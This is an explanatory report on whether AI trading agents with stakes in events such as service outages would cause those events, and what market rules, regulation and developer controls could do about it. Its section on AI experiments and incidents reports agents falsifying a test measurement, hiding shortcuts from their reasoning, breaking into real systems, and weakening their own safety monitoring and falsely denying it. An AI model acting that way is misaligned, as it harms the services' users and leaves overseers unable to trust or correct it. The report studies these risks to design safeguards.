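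The total profit is harder to establish. Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators, which made $8.2 million in the labelled rounds over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional dealers $0.6 million. But the total is inflated because the test for manipulators was trading in at least five of those rounds and making at least $2,000 from them, which some honest traders would pass by luck. The researchers treat the fact that the 821 wallets roughly broke even in normal rounds as a sign that their advantage came from manipulation, but traders who were only lucky in the labelled rounds would show much the same pattern.

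They also considered the innocent explanation that the bursts were dealers who had sold contracts buying Bitcoin to hedge. But a dealer's exposure builds up gradually over the round, and the buying came all at once at the end. Many of the pushes also overturned results that had looked almost certain, when a dealer would have had almost nothing left to hedge.

The best evidence that traders were doing this on purpose is that the signs of it faded once it stopped being profitable. In August 2026, after press reports about the study, Polymarket began settling on an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Over the next 79 days, the extra burst in near-even rounds and the reversal were both too small to detect. When a large burst still went against a side with a 90% chance or better, the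 underdog won 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in normal rounds. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had never had much of a problem, with a final jump of about 7% and no price reversal afterwards.

Polymarket achieved this by making the outcome harder to influence, without limiting anyone's stake or asking what traders owned. An exchange could do something similar for outages by settling a contract on total downtime over a month instead of on the status page at one moment, although an agent that could keep the service down for days would still profit.

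### What an insurable-interest rule would have done

The rule proposed for AI agents needs a bad event to name, and only some of these cases have one.

| Case | Who could decide the outcome | Who had the bet | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the Union | Santos | Santos | None, because neither outcome is a loss |
| Baseball pitches | The pitchers | The gamblers | Blocks the bets if a pitch outside the strike zone counts as the loss |
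| Coinbase call | The chief executive | Strangers | None |
| Dortmund | The bomber | The bomber | Blocks the options, assuming he owned no shares to protect |
| Five-minute Bitcoin | Anyone with enough money | The same traders | Little, because people disagree about which direction is bad |

Macey and Enriques make a related distinction between contracts that reward real harm, such as murder or arson, and those that merely let traders cheat other bettors. Requiring an insurable interest deals with the first group. For the second, an exchange could ban trading by anyone with influence over the event. Kalshi already has such a rule, which applies "no matter the scale and importance of the influence" (quoted by Akin Gump). Under that rule, Kalshi fined two candidates $2,246 and $6,229 for trading on their own elections and suspended both for five years.

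Taken literally, that rule would stop a voter from trading on an election. It would also stop the company that runs the payment service from buying outage contracts, even though the company may have the most to lose from an outage. Insurance law, by contrast, lets a homeowner insure the house she controls.

Another difficulty is that the Bitcoin contracts pay a fixed amount however far the price moves. Someone who owns $100,000 of Bitcoin loses about $66 if the price falls by 0.066%, the median size of a five-minute move. She could buy 60 contracts that each pay $1 if the price falls and still be worse off after a typical fall. But if the price ends a fraction of a cent below the line, her Bitcoin has lost almost nothing and the contracts pay $60. So she passes the test on average but fails it in near-even rounds, when pushing the price is most likely to change the outcome.

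### Why accurate prices do not settle the question

There is good evidence that attempts to manipulate prices usually fail. In a model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, a manipulator loses money to better-informed traders. The chance to win that money gives people more reason to do research, which can make the price more accurate. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that manipulation attempts had only temporary effects, both in a century of political betting and in a field experiment they ran.

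Newer markets may correct themselves more slowly. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated election betting in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* and found that a rich trader with a mistaken view can move the price for a while, and for longer if other traders follow the price or learn slowly. They note that many earlier studies used markets that strictly limited how much each trader could bet, sometimes to a few thousand dollars. In 2024, by contrast, Polymarket found that one French trader had bet $45 million on Donald Trump.

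Hanson, who helped design the 2003 market, also wants people with inside information to trade. "The purpose of the market is to inform decisions," he told Roytburg, and prices are more accurate if the people who know the answer take part. He accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, and he doesn't dispute that the soldier's bet was an operational risk. But he argues that any law that stops officials from trading should, by the same logic, stop them from talking to reporters.

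His argument is persuasive for a trader who only knows what will happen, but it treats the event as fixed, as the proof for the Brier score does, so it doesn't carry over to a trader who can cause the event. Suppose an outage has a 20% chance and its contract costs 20 cents. An agent with administrator access buys until the price reaches 60 cents, then takes the service down. Traders who correctly thought 60 cents was too high, and sold to the agent, lose their money, whereas someone who only manipulated the price would on average have lost money to them. The market's Brier score on the outage also improves, from −0.64 at the old price to −0.16 at the new one, so anyone who judged the market by its accuracy would count the sabotage as a success.

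The operator might still notice the rising price in time to prevent the outage, which is the kind of benefit Hanson has in mind. That requires a delay between the trade and the act, and the Bitcoin traders needed only seconds between the two. Honest traders may also leave once they suspect that somebody else controls the result. Dai and colleagues found that in near-even rounds on Polymarket, the volume of standing offers near the market price was about 64% lower at the close, relative to the usual pattern.

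### What the detected cases leave unknown

The people who got caught were not very careful. Santos announced his plans on social media, Clase sent text messages, and the Dortmund bomber bought options through the team hotel's internet connection. Someone who hid their sabotage better would look like a good forecaster.

Searching trading records for suspicious winners helps only partly. Macey and Enriques describe a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that flagged 967 of about 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders. The flagged accounts made 0.2% of trades by volume and earned 1.3% of profits. The method looks for implausibly good records, suspicious timing and a willingness to buy at almost any price. Someone who controls a single event and bets on it once may not have enough of a record to stand out.

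The other missing number is how many people had the chance to cheat and didn't. US-regulated exchanges listed more than 8,000 event contracts in May 2026, but nobody has published a count of how many depended on one person's decision, or how many of those people traded. A short list of offenders could mean that few people cheat or that few get caught. The Bitcoin study comes closest to a full count, but those traders only had to place a large order on an open exchange, where it blended in with other orders. Few engineers could take down a payment service that discreetly, and many would refuse to. The rate at which traders pushed Bitcoin's price therefore can't be used to estimate how often an outage contract would lead to sabotage.

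## Experiments and incidents: what is known about AI forecasters and trading agents

AI agents already earn rewards for forecasting live events, and some trade on them with real money. Recent models have also cheated on tests and broken into outside systems. But no published experiment seems to have given a language model both a stake in an outcome and the means to change it, so nobody knows how often an agent like the one at the payment service would cause an outage to win its bet.

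### Rewards on live questions

Most published training projects use past questions, which the model can't influence, but searches for information about those questions can reveal the answers. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned while 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi were still open, then repeated the searches after the questions had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages. The new results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. For example, a match preview can keep its old date after the publisher replaces it with the final score. A model trained with such search results may learn to find leaked answers instead of forecasting.

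Live questions avoid that problem. In FutureWorld, the training system that scores forecasts a day later, Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days on up to 500 questions a day. The models' accuracy and calibration improved, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

These agents could only search, but some of their questions would be risky for an agent that could do more. For example, one question in FutureWorld's daily test asks which words Google will use in its next earnings call. As the Coinbase case showed, one person on the call can determine the answer. An outcome bonus wouldn't help in FutureWorld as it stands, because Han and colleagues train by comparing four attempts at the same question, which cancels out any bonus the attempts share.

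Han and colleagues also describe a live system from the company UniPat AI that scores the model's research against a rubric, regardless of the outcome. This removes the reward for influencing events, much as flat pay with audits does.

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy on live questions too, but the prize money goes to the people who build the bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that 66% of the winning builders in one tournament checked their bots' logs or worst misses by hand. Builders who keep whatever scores well select for high scores, regardless of how the bots achieved them.

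The review also found that 38% of winners capped their bots' forecasts, probably because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that can't submit a forecast above 98%. With that cap, removing any gain from an outage would take a bonus of 0.96 under the Brier score and about 3.9 under the logarithmic score. Developers who wanted to use a bonus could therefore start from a cap that some forecasters already have.

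### Accuracy against experts and markets

The best AI forecasters are now close to skilled people in accuracy, but there is little evidence that they beat market prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The leading system came from Cassi AI.

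The superforecasters in that comparison last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from then. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasting firm Good Judgment, objects that a 2024 snapshot doesn't represent people who are still competing. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. On Metaculus's own questions, professional forecasters still outperformed individual bots in May 2026.

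ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current price for questions that come from markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether they improved on it. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11 had beaten the price once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

Tao and colleagues tested four models on questions opened in September 2026 and hid the market price from them. All four did worse than the market, whose opening prices had an average Brier score of −0.215, only slightly better than the −0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Murphy's agent beat a baseline of market prices and historical frequencies on 400 past questions, but its lead on the market questions alone was not statistically significant.

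How well models forecast relative to the market also depends on timing. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with Kalshi prices at five points in the life of each contract. Just after opening, four models beat the market, and the best had an average squared error 17% lower than the market's. Just before closing, all ten did worse than the market, and the same model's error was 83% higher. These are older models, and the paper gives no margins of error.

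An agent that forecasts only slightly better than the market can gain much more by changing the event than by predicting it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an outage occurs costs 20 cents, and research shows that the true risk is 22%. Buying it earns an average of 2 cents. An agent that buys it and then causes the outage earns 80 cents, forty times as much. The incentive to cause the outage may also be greatest near the deadline, when research adds least to what the price already reflects and there is little time to undo the damage.

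### Agents that trade for their users

Polystrat is an AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. According to *The Price Machine*, a newsletter article, users describe their strategy in plain English, and the agent made more than 4,200 trades in the first month after its February 2026 launch. About 37% of the deployed agents reported a profit. The head of Valory, the company behind Polystrat, said in Sandmark's *AI Agents Take The Reins Of Prediction Markets* that the agent works within a constrained framework and that users keep control of their wallets.

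Those precautions protect the user's money, but whether an agent can affect the events it bets on depends on its other tools. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog mentions OpenClaw, software that gives personal agents broad permissions and tools. A user who connected a trading account to such an agent could accidentally create the payment-service problem.

Nobody seems to have measured AI agents' share of trading. BlockEden.xyz (2026) says they account for over 30% of prediction-market volume, while NewYorkCityServers (2026) says they account for over 30% of wallet activity on Polymarket, which is a different quantity. Both companies sell services to people who run such agents. NewYorkCityServers also says that over 37% of AI agents on Polymarket are profitable, which looks like the Polystrat figure applied to all agents there.

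The best available count covers automated trading in general. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. It classed a wallet as automated if it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. These wallets were 0.5% of the total, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. The test misses slower bots and can't distinguish a language model from a simple script.

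Many trading bots don't need to forecast. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) describes one that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 in a month by reacting to cryptocurrency prices before Polymarket's prices caught up. The article also reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets were bots. But Bitquery found that over nine days in August, machine-run wallets lost money overall, even before fees, and 34% of them finished ahead, compared with 38% of other wallets.

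Bitquery found that bots accounted for 55% of the money traded in the last 15 minutes before a contract settled, but only 16% when settlement was more than a week away. The last-minute trading includes five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where traders seem to have influenced the result. Bitquery didn't look for manipulation, so its figures don't show how bots affect outcomes.

### Evidence that models respond to a stake

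An outcome bonus or a charge to an agent's account works only if it changes what the agent does, and some evidence suggests it would. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026), language models traded in a simulated market on events two years away. They put 17% of their wealth into the market when their positions earned no interest and 62% when they did. But Maresca set the event's true probability, so the traders had a stake in the outcome but could not change it.

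*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises related experiments. In one, by Kirshner and colleagues, models playing employers tended to choose enforceable incentive contracts over trust, and models playing workers chose how much costly effort to make. More deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what economic theory predicts. In another, by Phelps and Ranson, a model's earlier training could outweigh what its current user wanted. A model trained to avoid harm might therefore ignore a bet that rewards harm, at least sometimes.

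Some traders in simulations manipulate because the experimenter tells them to. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) instructed certain models to work out the right answer and then bet against it. This tests how well a market works with hostile traders in it, but provides little evidence about whether a model would manipulate anything for its own profit.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which trading programs learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimated profits for every action in every situation and updates it after each trade. In one set of simulations, programs that never communicated learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their joint profits. In quiet markets, they did this by punishing any program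 that traded more aggressively. In very noisy markets, they stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results.

The programs in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by the same three economists, could also plan ahead. When an asset's true value rose, they bought together and pushed the price well above that value. Other investors bought because the price was rising, and the programs then sold to them. Price manipulation can therefore be profitable if enough traders follow the trend, even though informed traders usually make it unprofitable.

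That is good evidence that reward alone can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show that reward can produce sabotage, because the programs could move the asset's price but not its true value, which the simulation set independently. The programs were also tables of numbers, without a language model's training on how people expect it to behave. Goldstein argues that results from such experiments should carry over to real markets because AI agents can't tell a simulation from a real market. This is true of a table, but a language model may well form a view about whether it is being tested.

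### Gamed tests and real break-ins

Some models change an outcome used to judge them. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes a coding agent that had to sort a list within a time limit. When its honest attempts failed, it falsified the speed measurement and acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was deceptive. This is like a forecaster editing the status page rather than changing the event. But the agent was trying to pass a test rather than win a bet, and its instructions had encouraged creativity.

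Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. It also describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who relied on that reasoning to detect sabotage would have missed more of it after the penalty.

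In 2026 several companies also disclosed that their agents had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents between July and September. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, and they believed it, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

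None of these agents had a bet on the result. The incidents show that current agents can be skilled enough to disrupt a service they were never given access to, and that they may do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. The incidents provide no evidence that a financial stake would make such harm more likely.

Evidence on whether agents conceal what they have done is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents weakened their own safety monitoring, and that one agent falsely denied doing so. An insurable-interest rule rewards an agent for hiding a loss, so it is as important to know how often agents lie about losses as how often they cause them.

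### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test the payment-service example directly. Each run would give an agent its own simulated service, with the same tools and the same job of keeping the service up, forecasting outages and recording any that happen. A second language model could simulate the tools, as in Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, so that no real system is at risk. Chopra told the agent to make money "by any means necessary", but the instructions in this test should be neutral, since otherwise a harmful act might only show that the agent was obedient.

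The researchers would assign each agent's contracts at random, so that good forecasting couldn't be mistaken for sabotage. Some agents would also lose $1,500 from their account after an outage.

| Contracts held | Charge after an outage | Net exposure | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | How often agents cause outages by accident |
| 1,000 that pay if there is an outage | $0 | +$1,000 | Whether a stake in the outage leads to sabotage |
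| 1,000 that pay if there is no outage | $0 | −$1,000 | Whether the direction of the stake matters |
| 1,400 that pay if there is an outage | $1,500 | −$100 | Behaviour just inside the insurable-interest rule |
| 1,600 that pay if there is an outage | $1,500 | +$100 | Behaviour just outside it |
| 5,000 that pay if there is an outage | $1,500 | +$3,500 | Whether larger stakes cause more sabotage |

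The studies of car theft and arson couldn't show whether behaviour changes when the payout exceeds the loss, but comparing the agents with 1,400 and 1,600 contracts would. If sabotage is about as common with 1,600 contracts as with 1,400, but much more common with 5,000, keeping stakes small matters more than the exact threshold.

Other agents would earn a Brier score instead of holding contracts, and half of them would also get an outcome bonus of 1. The researchers would vary the warning signs so that the honest forecast is sometimes 20% and sometimes 90%. The bonus should make the most difference after a 90% forecast, when it turns the agent's gain from an outage into a loss.

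To measure concealment, the researchers would cause some outages themselves and keep a log that the agent can't alter. They would then count how often the agent leaves an outage off the status page or gives a false account of it. They would need to measure both sabotage and concealment, because a bonus could reduce sabotage from 5% of runs to 1% and still leave customers worse off if it raised hidden outages from 2% to 10%.

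Sabotage may be rare, so the experiment would need many runs. If no agent in 300 runs caused an outage, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Reliably distinguishing a 2% rate from a 5% rate takes about 600 runs for each row of the table.

An agent might also leave the service alone because it never noticed that it could profit from an outage. Krueger and colleagues point out that an incentive can be present without a learner pursuing it, because of limited ability or chance. After each run, the researchers could ask the agent how an outage would have changed its balance. They should also check that it can do the job honestly when it has no incentive to cheat. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) included such a check. Four models acted as finance managers under threat of dismissal for repeated losses, and all four reported the accounts correctly in the two years when the company made a profit.

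The researchers should then repeat the experiment with agents trained on these rewards, because an agent that ignores a balance stated in its instructions might still learn from a score. Each attempt would have its own service in the first version of the experiment, and all attempts at a question would share one in the second. If the arithmetic of group comparison is right, the bonus should discourage sabotage in the first version and have no effect in the second.

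Many agents would probably suspect that the service was simulated, which might make them more reckless or more careful. The sabotage rate would then be a poor guide to what agents do in real companies. But the suspicion should be about equally common whatever stake an agent was given, so differences between the rows would still show the stake's effect. If agents caused outages equally often whichever way they had bet, the insurable-interest rule would not prevent the outages, and a developer would have to restrict the agents' access to the service instead.

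## Legal and regulatory record: what enforcement can and cannot reach

A government can stop people profiting from sabotage by banning contracts that reward it or by punishing saboteurs afterwards. Macey and Enriques call these contract regulation and conduct regulation. They accept that stock markets need conduct regulation, because companies raise capital there and closing the market would do more harm than the cheating. But the public loses very little if a contract on a referee's next call is banned. Banning outage contracts also means that courts don't have to work out later why an engineer changed a setting.

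Turk and co-authors, cited by Macey and Enriques, would instead rely on punishment. They would make outcome manipulation a per se violation (unlawful in itself) and enforce that rule aggressively. They also want well-informed traders to stay in the market, which a ban on listing would prevent.

Punishment deters sabotage only if the saboteur thinks they might be caught. If sabotage would earn an agent $3,000 on average and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $30,000 to deter it. A per se rule makes it easier to win a case against a known saboteur but doesn't help identify saboteurs.

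### What Rule 180.1 covers

The main conduct rule for US derivatives is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It prohibits fraud and price manipulation involving futures and swaps, and many event contracts legally count as swaps. It also covers trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

In May 2026, the CFTC sued a Google engineer named Spagnuolo, alleging that he looked up the company's unreleased "Year in Search" rankings and used them to make about $1.2 million on 23 contracts. He allegedly misused his employer's information, but he didn't need to change the rankings to profit. Macey and Enriques point out that someone who controls an outcome may not have taken information from anyone. For example, a candidate who bets on her own withdrawal and then withdraws has used only her knowledge of her own plans.

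The CFTC could act against George Santos because his posts had misled other traders. If he had quietly bought No contracts and stayed at home, the CFTC would have had no false statement to punish, although he would still have broken Kalshi's own rules. An agent that takes down a payment service may break other laws, such as those on computer crime, whether or not it has bet on the outage.

General fraud statutes don't cover every misuse of confidential information. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that confidential government information about planned decisions is not "property" under the wire and securities fraud statutes. In 2025 it held that business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company it came from.

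### The December rule on which contracts may trade

The CFTC may bar an event contract that is contrary to the public interest and involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the statute also lets the agency add similar activities. In 2024 the CFTC proposed to treat every contract in these categories as contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that plan in February 2026, proposed a case-by-case test in June and approved a final rule on December 4.

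According to the investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the final rule keeps the two steps of the June proposal. The CFTC first decides whether the contract "involves" a listed activity. A contract does so only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. If it does, the agency decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

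The June text, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), explains how the agency would make the second decision. It would consider how useful the prices are, how easily people could manipulate the contract or misuse secrets, and whether the exchange is able to police it. No single factor is decisive. Small changes to a contract can make a large difference:

| Likely to be barred | Similar contract with a better chance |
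|---|---|
| A specific crime | The crime rate across an area over a long period |
| The outcome of one pitch | The final score |
| An injury to a named athlete | The athlete's statistics for the season |
| A spin of a roulette wheel | The winner of a poker tournament |
| A foreign leader leaving office by any route | The same leader leaving by election defeat, resignation or another listed route that excludes assassination |

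The CFTC's reasoning about sports would apply well to outages. The agency worries less about contracts on final scores than about contracts on single pitches, because many players contribute to a score but one player can decide the result of a pitch. An outage contract is more like a contract on a pitch, since one administrator can take the service down.

But the CFTC would weigh that risk under this rule only if the contract involved a listed activity. Under the June guidance, a contract on a leader leaving office for any reason involves assassination, because an assassination could trigger the payout. If the final guidance keeps this approach, an outage contract might involve unlawful activity, because criminal hacking can cause an outage. The exchange could then redraft the contract to pay only for equipment faults and failed updates, but an administrator could still make sabotage look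 like a failed update.

Redrafting can also shift the bad incentive to traders who hold No contracts. Under the redrafted contract on a foreign leader, an assassin who held No contracts would win, because the leader would never leave office in one of the listed ways. The exchange could prevent this by cancelling the contract after an assassination.

Contracts on which words a chief executive says, or whether a politician attends a speech, don't normally involve a listed activity. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the CFTC has separately told exchanges to address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing these contracts. Exchanges also have a general duty not to list contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, and that duty applies to outage contracts too.

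Timing is another weakness. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) warned that, under the June proposal, a contract could start trading before the CFTC issued a final decision against it. By then, traders might already have a reason to cause the event.

The June proposal's public-interest factors don't include insurable interest or a trader's own exposure. The CFTC considers whether a contract could help people manage risk, but not whether a particular buyer has a risk to manage. It says that direct use for hedging is of limited importance, because prices can guide other decisions. For instance, a property firm that never buys contracts on a local team could still use their prices when deciding how to protect an investment near the stadium. Gayed describes the final rule as applying the same kind of test to the contract. The EU's ban on uncovered swaps, by contrast, depends on what the buyer already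 holds. Under the US approach, a shop that loses sales during an outage and an agent that can cause one are equally free to buy a listed contract, unless the exchange has its own rule against it.

### The November rule on who is trading

A separate rule, which the CFTC approved on November 23, should give the agency and exchanges better information about traders (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From January 29, 2027, it will move event contracts to the reporting system used for futures and require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

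Under the proposal behind the rule, exchanges would have to collect customers' occupations and employers, as DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* explains. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts* says the default reporting level would be 25 contracts. At 20 cents each, 25 outage contracts cost $5, so that threshold would catch almost any position worth cheating for.

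Knowing a trader's employer would help an exchange notice that someone at the payment service was buying outage contracts, but it would be less useful for AI agents. Suppose a freelance designer runs an agent that maintains a client's servers and also trades for her. The exchange's records would list her as a self-employed designer, without indicating that the agent could take down the client's service.

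The proposal also applied only to contracts on registered US exchanges, and only where traders pay their maximum possible loss in advance, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Traders can use other markets, and the CFTC treats this as a reason not to bar a popular contract, because a ban could push trading offshore, where the agency has less oversight.

Anyone can follow a wallet's trades on markets that run on a blockchain, a public record of transactions. Macey and Enriques note that the record doesn't reveal who ultimately owns the wallet or where the owner got their information. Investigators can sometimes trace the money that funded it, but a suspicious pattern still isn't proof. Macey and Enriques cite a study by Mitts and Ofir that flagged unusual trading on Polymarket. Of the 197,705 flagged positions whose outcomes were known, 75.0% won, compared with the 74.4% that prices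 implied. The most suspicious positions did much better, but the trading data can't show whether those traders were skilled, had inside information or influenced the event.

### What an insurable-interest rule would have to check

To apply the proposed rule, someone would first have to establish who owns the agent. An exchange can verify an account holder, and the November rule should improve its records. But the account holder's name doesn't show which model places the orders or who instructs it. A user could also let somebody else's agent trade through a verified account.

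Each exchange can see the owner's positions only in the contracts it handles. The CFTC could combine reports from registered exchanges, but these would leave out offshore wallets, private bets and bets against the payment company's shares. John McDougall used a similar gap to over-insure his cargo.

Copies of the agent make it harder to decide which positions to add together. If a thousand unrelated customers run the same model, treating them as one trader could stop a shop from insuring itself because strangers had already bought contracts. Treating every copy separately would let one owner give the contracts to one copy and the server access to another. A reasonable compromise is to add together the positions of copies that share an owner, a reward or a source of instructions, though this would miss copies that cooperate without any of those links.

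The claimed loss needs evidence too. An auditor could estimate a shop's loss from its sales during earlier outages. Futures exchanges make a similar judgement when a business asks to exceed a position limit to hedge a commercial risk. An agent's loss may be only a promised deduction, so the auditor would have to confirm that the principal will make the deduction and won't return the money later as a bonus.

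The payment company is best placed to check which agents can change its systems. It could give the exchange a list of accounts to block, much as the June proposal encourages exchanges to share information with sports leagues. The list would be out of date whenever someone granted a new permission, and it would miss an agent that broke in or paid an engineer. The company might also not want to reveal who its administrators are.

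Finally, the exchange must take the outcome from a source the agent can't control. It could use outside monitoring instead of the company's status page, but an agent might keep the monitored page working while customers' payments failed. Banks' records of completed payments would be harder to fake, though probably slower to obtain.

Checking all this for every trader would be impractical. Gayed reports that 1.55 million customer accounts traded sports contracts in December 2025. An exchange could limit the checks to large positions in events that are easy to sabotage, but an owner could then split a position among many small accounts.

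### A hedge on one exchange and a bet on another

Suppose the agent's owner hires it out to the payment service. If there is an outage, the service will deduct $1,500 from the owner's fee. The agent has bought 1,000 outage contracts on a registered exchange at 20 cents each, and the owner has bought another 4,000 at the same price through an offshore wallet.

| Position | If there is an outage | If there is no outage | Net exposure |
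|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contracts on the registered exchange | +$800 | −$200 | +$1,000 |
| Deduction from the fee | −$1,500 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Total the exchange can see | −$700 | −$200 | −$500 |
| 4,000 contracts in the offshore wallet | +$3,200 | −$800 | +$4,000 |
| True total | +$2,500 | −$1,000 | +$3,500 |

The owner gains $35 for every percentage point added to the risk, but the exchange would approve the position because the owner appears to lose $500 more if the service fails. The agent may know nothing about the wallet, so its own incentives may still be safe. But the owner can instruct it or a copy of it to make a dangerous change.

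The deduction can be misleading even without a second account. Suppose the owner runs the payment service's software for a fixed fee, sets the $1,500 charge, and takes the money from the agent's trading account. The charge then only moves money between two of the owner's accounts. Unless an outage hurts the owner in some other way, the owner's net exposure is +$1,000 counting only the registered exchange, and +$5,000 counting the wallet too. The charge might still restrain the agent, if its balance affects its decisions, but not the owner. Any rule for trading agents would have to test both the agent's exposure and the owner's.

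### What a developer can enforce

A developer that runs the agent on its own servers has powers that an exchange lacks. It can limit the agent to one account, block other trading sites and check every trade against the agent's permissions at that moment. It can also apply the rule where there is no market. An agent rewarded by Brier score for forecasting outages has a stake in whether they happen, but it holds no contract, so neither of the CFTC's new rules would cover it.

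A developer with that much control often doesn't need the insurable-interest rule. If it sees an agent holding both outage contracts and administrator access, it can take one away. The rule is useful mainly when an agent needs both, such as when it runs a shop's checkout system and buys protection against failures it could also cause. Even then, the shop could have a different person or agent buy the contracts, as long as the first agent doesn't share in the payout.

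The developer can't see a customer's offshore wallet either, or the agents the customer rents from other companies. If the developer has released the model's weights, a customer can run the model on private machines without the developer's restrictions or logs. Since some of OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring, the logs need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

Some developers would also profit from the sabotage. A developer that takes 10% of trading profits would earn $400 from the outage in the example if its share covered both accounts. An outside auditor could check the permissions and logs, but the developer would have to provide the original records rather than its own summary.

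### Who would bear liability

An agent can't go to prison or pay a fine larger than its balance, so penalties have to fall on a person or company. Rule 180.1 requires intentional or reckless conduct. An owner who orders an agent to cause an outage acts intentionally. An owner who gives an agent administrator access and a trading account, then tells it to make as much money as possible, may be reckless, particularly now that several companies have disclosed break-ins by their agents. An owner who had no reason to think the agent could reach the service would be harder to blame. Turk and co-authors' approach might make it less important to prove why the outage happened, but a court would still have to decide who was responsible for the agent's act.

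It would make sense to divide liability by what each party controls. The owner would be liable for its instructions and hidden positions, the developer for the safeguards it promised, and the payment company for the access it granted. Developers would have less reason to build good safeguards if only the owner were liable, and owners would have less reason to disclose their other accounts if the developer were liable for everything. The Alabama court in *Weldon* set a rough precedent for looking beyond the person who caused the harm when it held insurers liable for issuing policies to a woman who then killed her niece.

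Liability also has to fall on someone who can pay. A $30,000 fine won't deter an owner who trades through a company with $1,000 in assets. An exchange could partly solve this by holding the winnings from an outage contract until the payment company and an independent investigator had established the cause. A saboteur with 5,000 contracts would then risk losing the $5,000 payout, even if it had no other money. But honest winners would have to wait too, and an offshore exchange might attract them by paying at once.
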